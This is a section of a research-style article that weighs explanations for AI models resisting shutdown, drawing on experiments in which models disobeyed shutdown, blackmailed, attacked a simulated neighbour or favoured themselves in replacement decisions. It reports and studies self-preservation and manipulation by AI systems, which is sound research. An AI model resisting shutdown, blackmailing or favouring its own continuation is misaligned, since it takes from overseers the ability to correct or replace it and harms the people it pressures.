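### Telling the explanations apart

If a model resists shutdown only to complete its assigned task, it should stop resisting once the task is finished, cancelled or safely handed to another system. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that it did when they moved the shutdown to the end of the maths task. In ShutdownMod, the message that a task had been cancelled produced the least disobedience in all three collections. This is weaker evidence because the message did not mention shutdown. The blackmail without an assigned goal counts against the task-completion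 explanation, at least for the models in that experiment.

If models are imitating human writing, their behaviour should change with the kind of story they seem to be in, even when the consequences stay the same. GPT-4o fits this prediction. It attacked its starving neighbour much less often when an added sentence described the world as a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit, since the added sentence made no difference to how often it attacked. A more decisive experiment would be to train two models on the same text, but with stories and arguments about survival removed for one of them. If only the model trained on the full text resisted shutdown, imitation would be the likely cause.

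Bengio thinks imitating people may strengthen a model's instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. If he is right, removing either the unfinished task or the stories alone would reduce its resistance but not end it.

A model would show a learned preference for survival if it gave up something to stay on when it had no task, and did so however researchers described the situation. *Existential Indifference* describes a related test called TBSP, in which a model decides whether one AI system should replace another, sometimes playing the current system and sometimes the proposed replacement. If it exaggerates the drawbacks of switching when it is the current system but dismisses them when it is the replacement, it is favouring itself. A model could also do this by imitating people, who defend their own jobs in much the same way.

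ShutdownMod cannot settle the question by itself, because its agents always had goals from their instructions. Biyani and colleagues suggest using it on models deliberately trained to have bad goals. The models trained to value their own operation would be good candidates. Researchers could compare them with copies that lack this training, testing both after a task was complete, when only a preference for staying on would give a model a reason to refuse shutdown.
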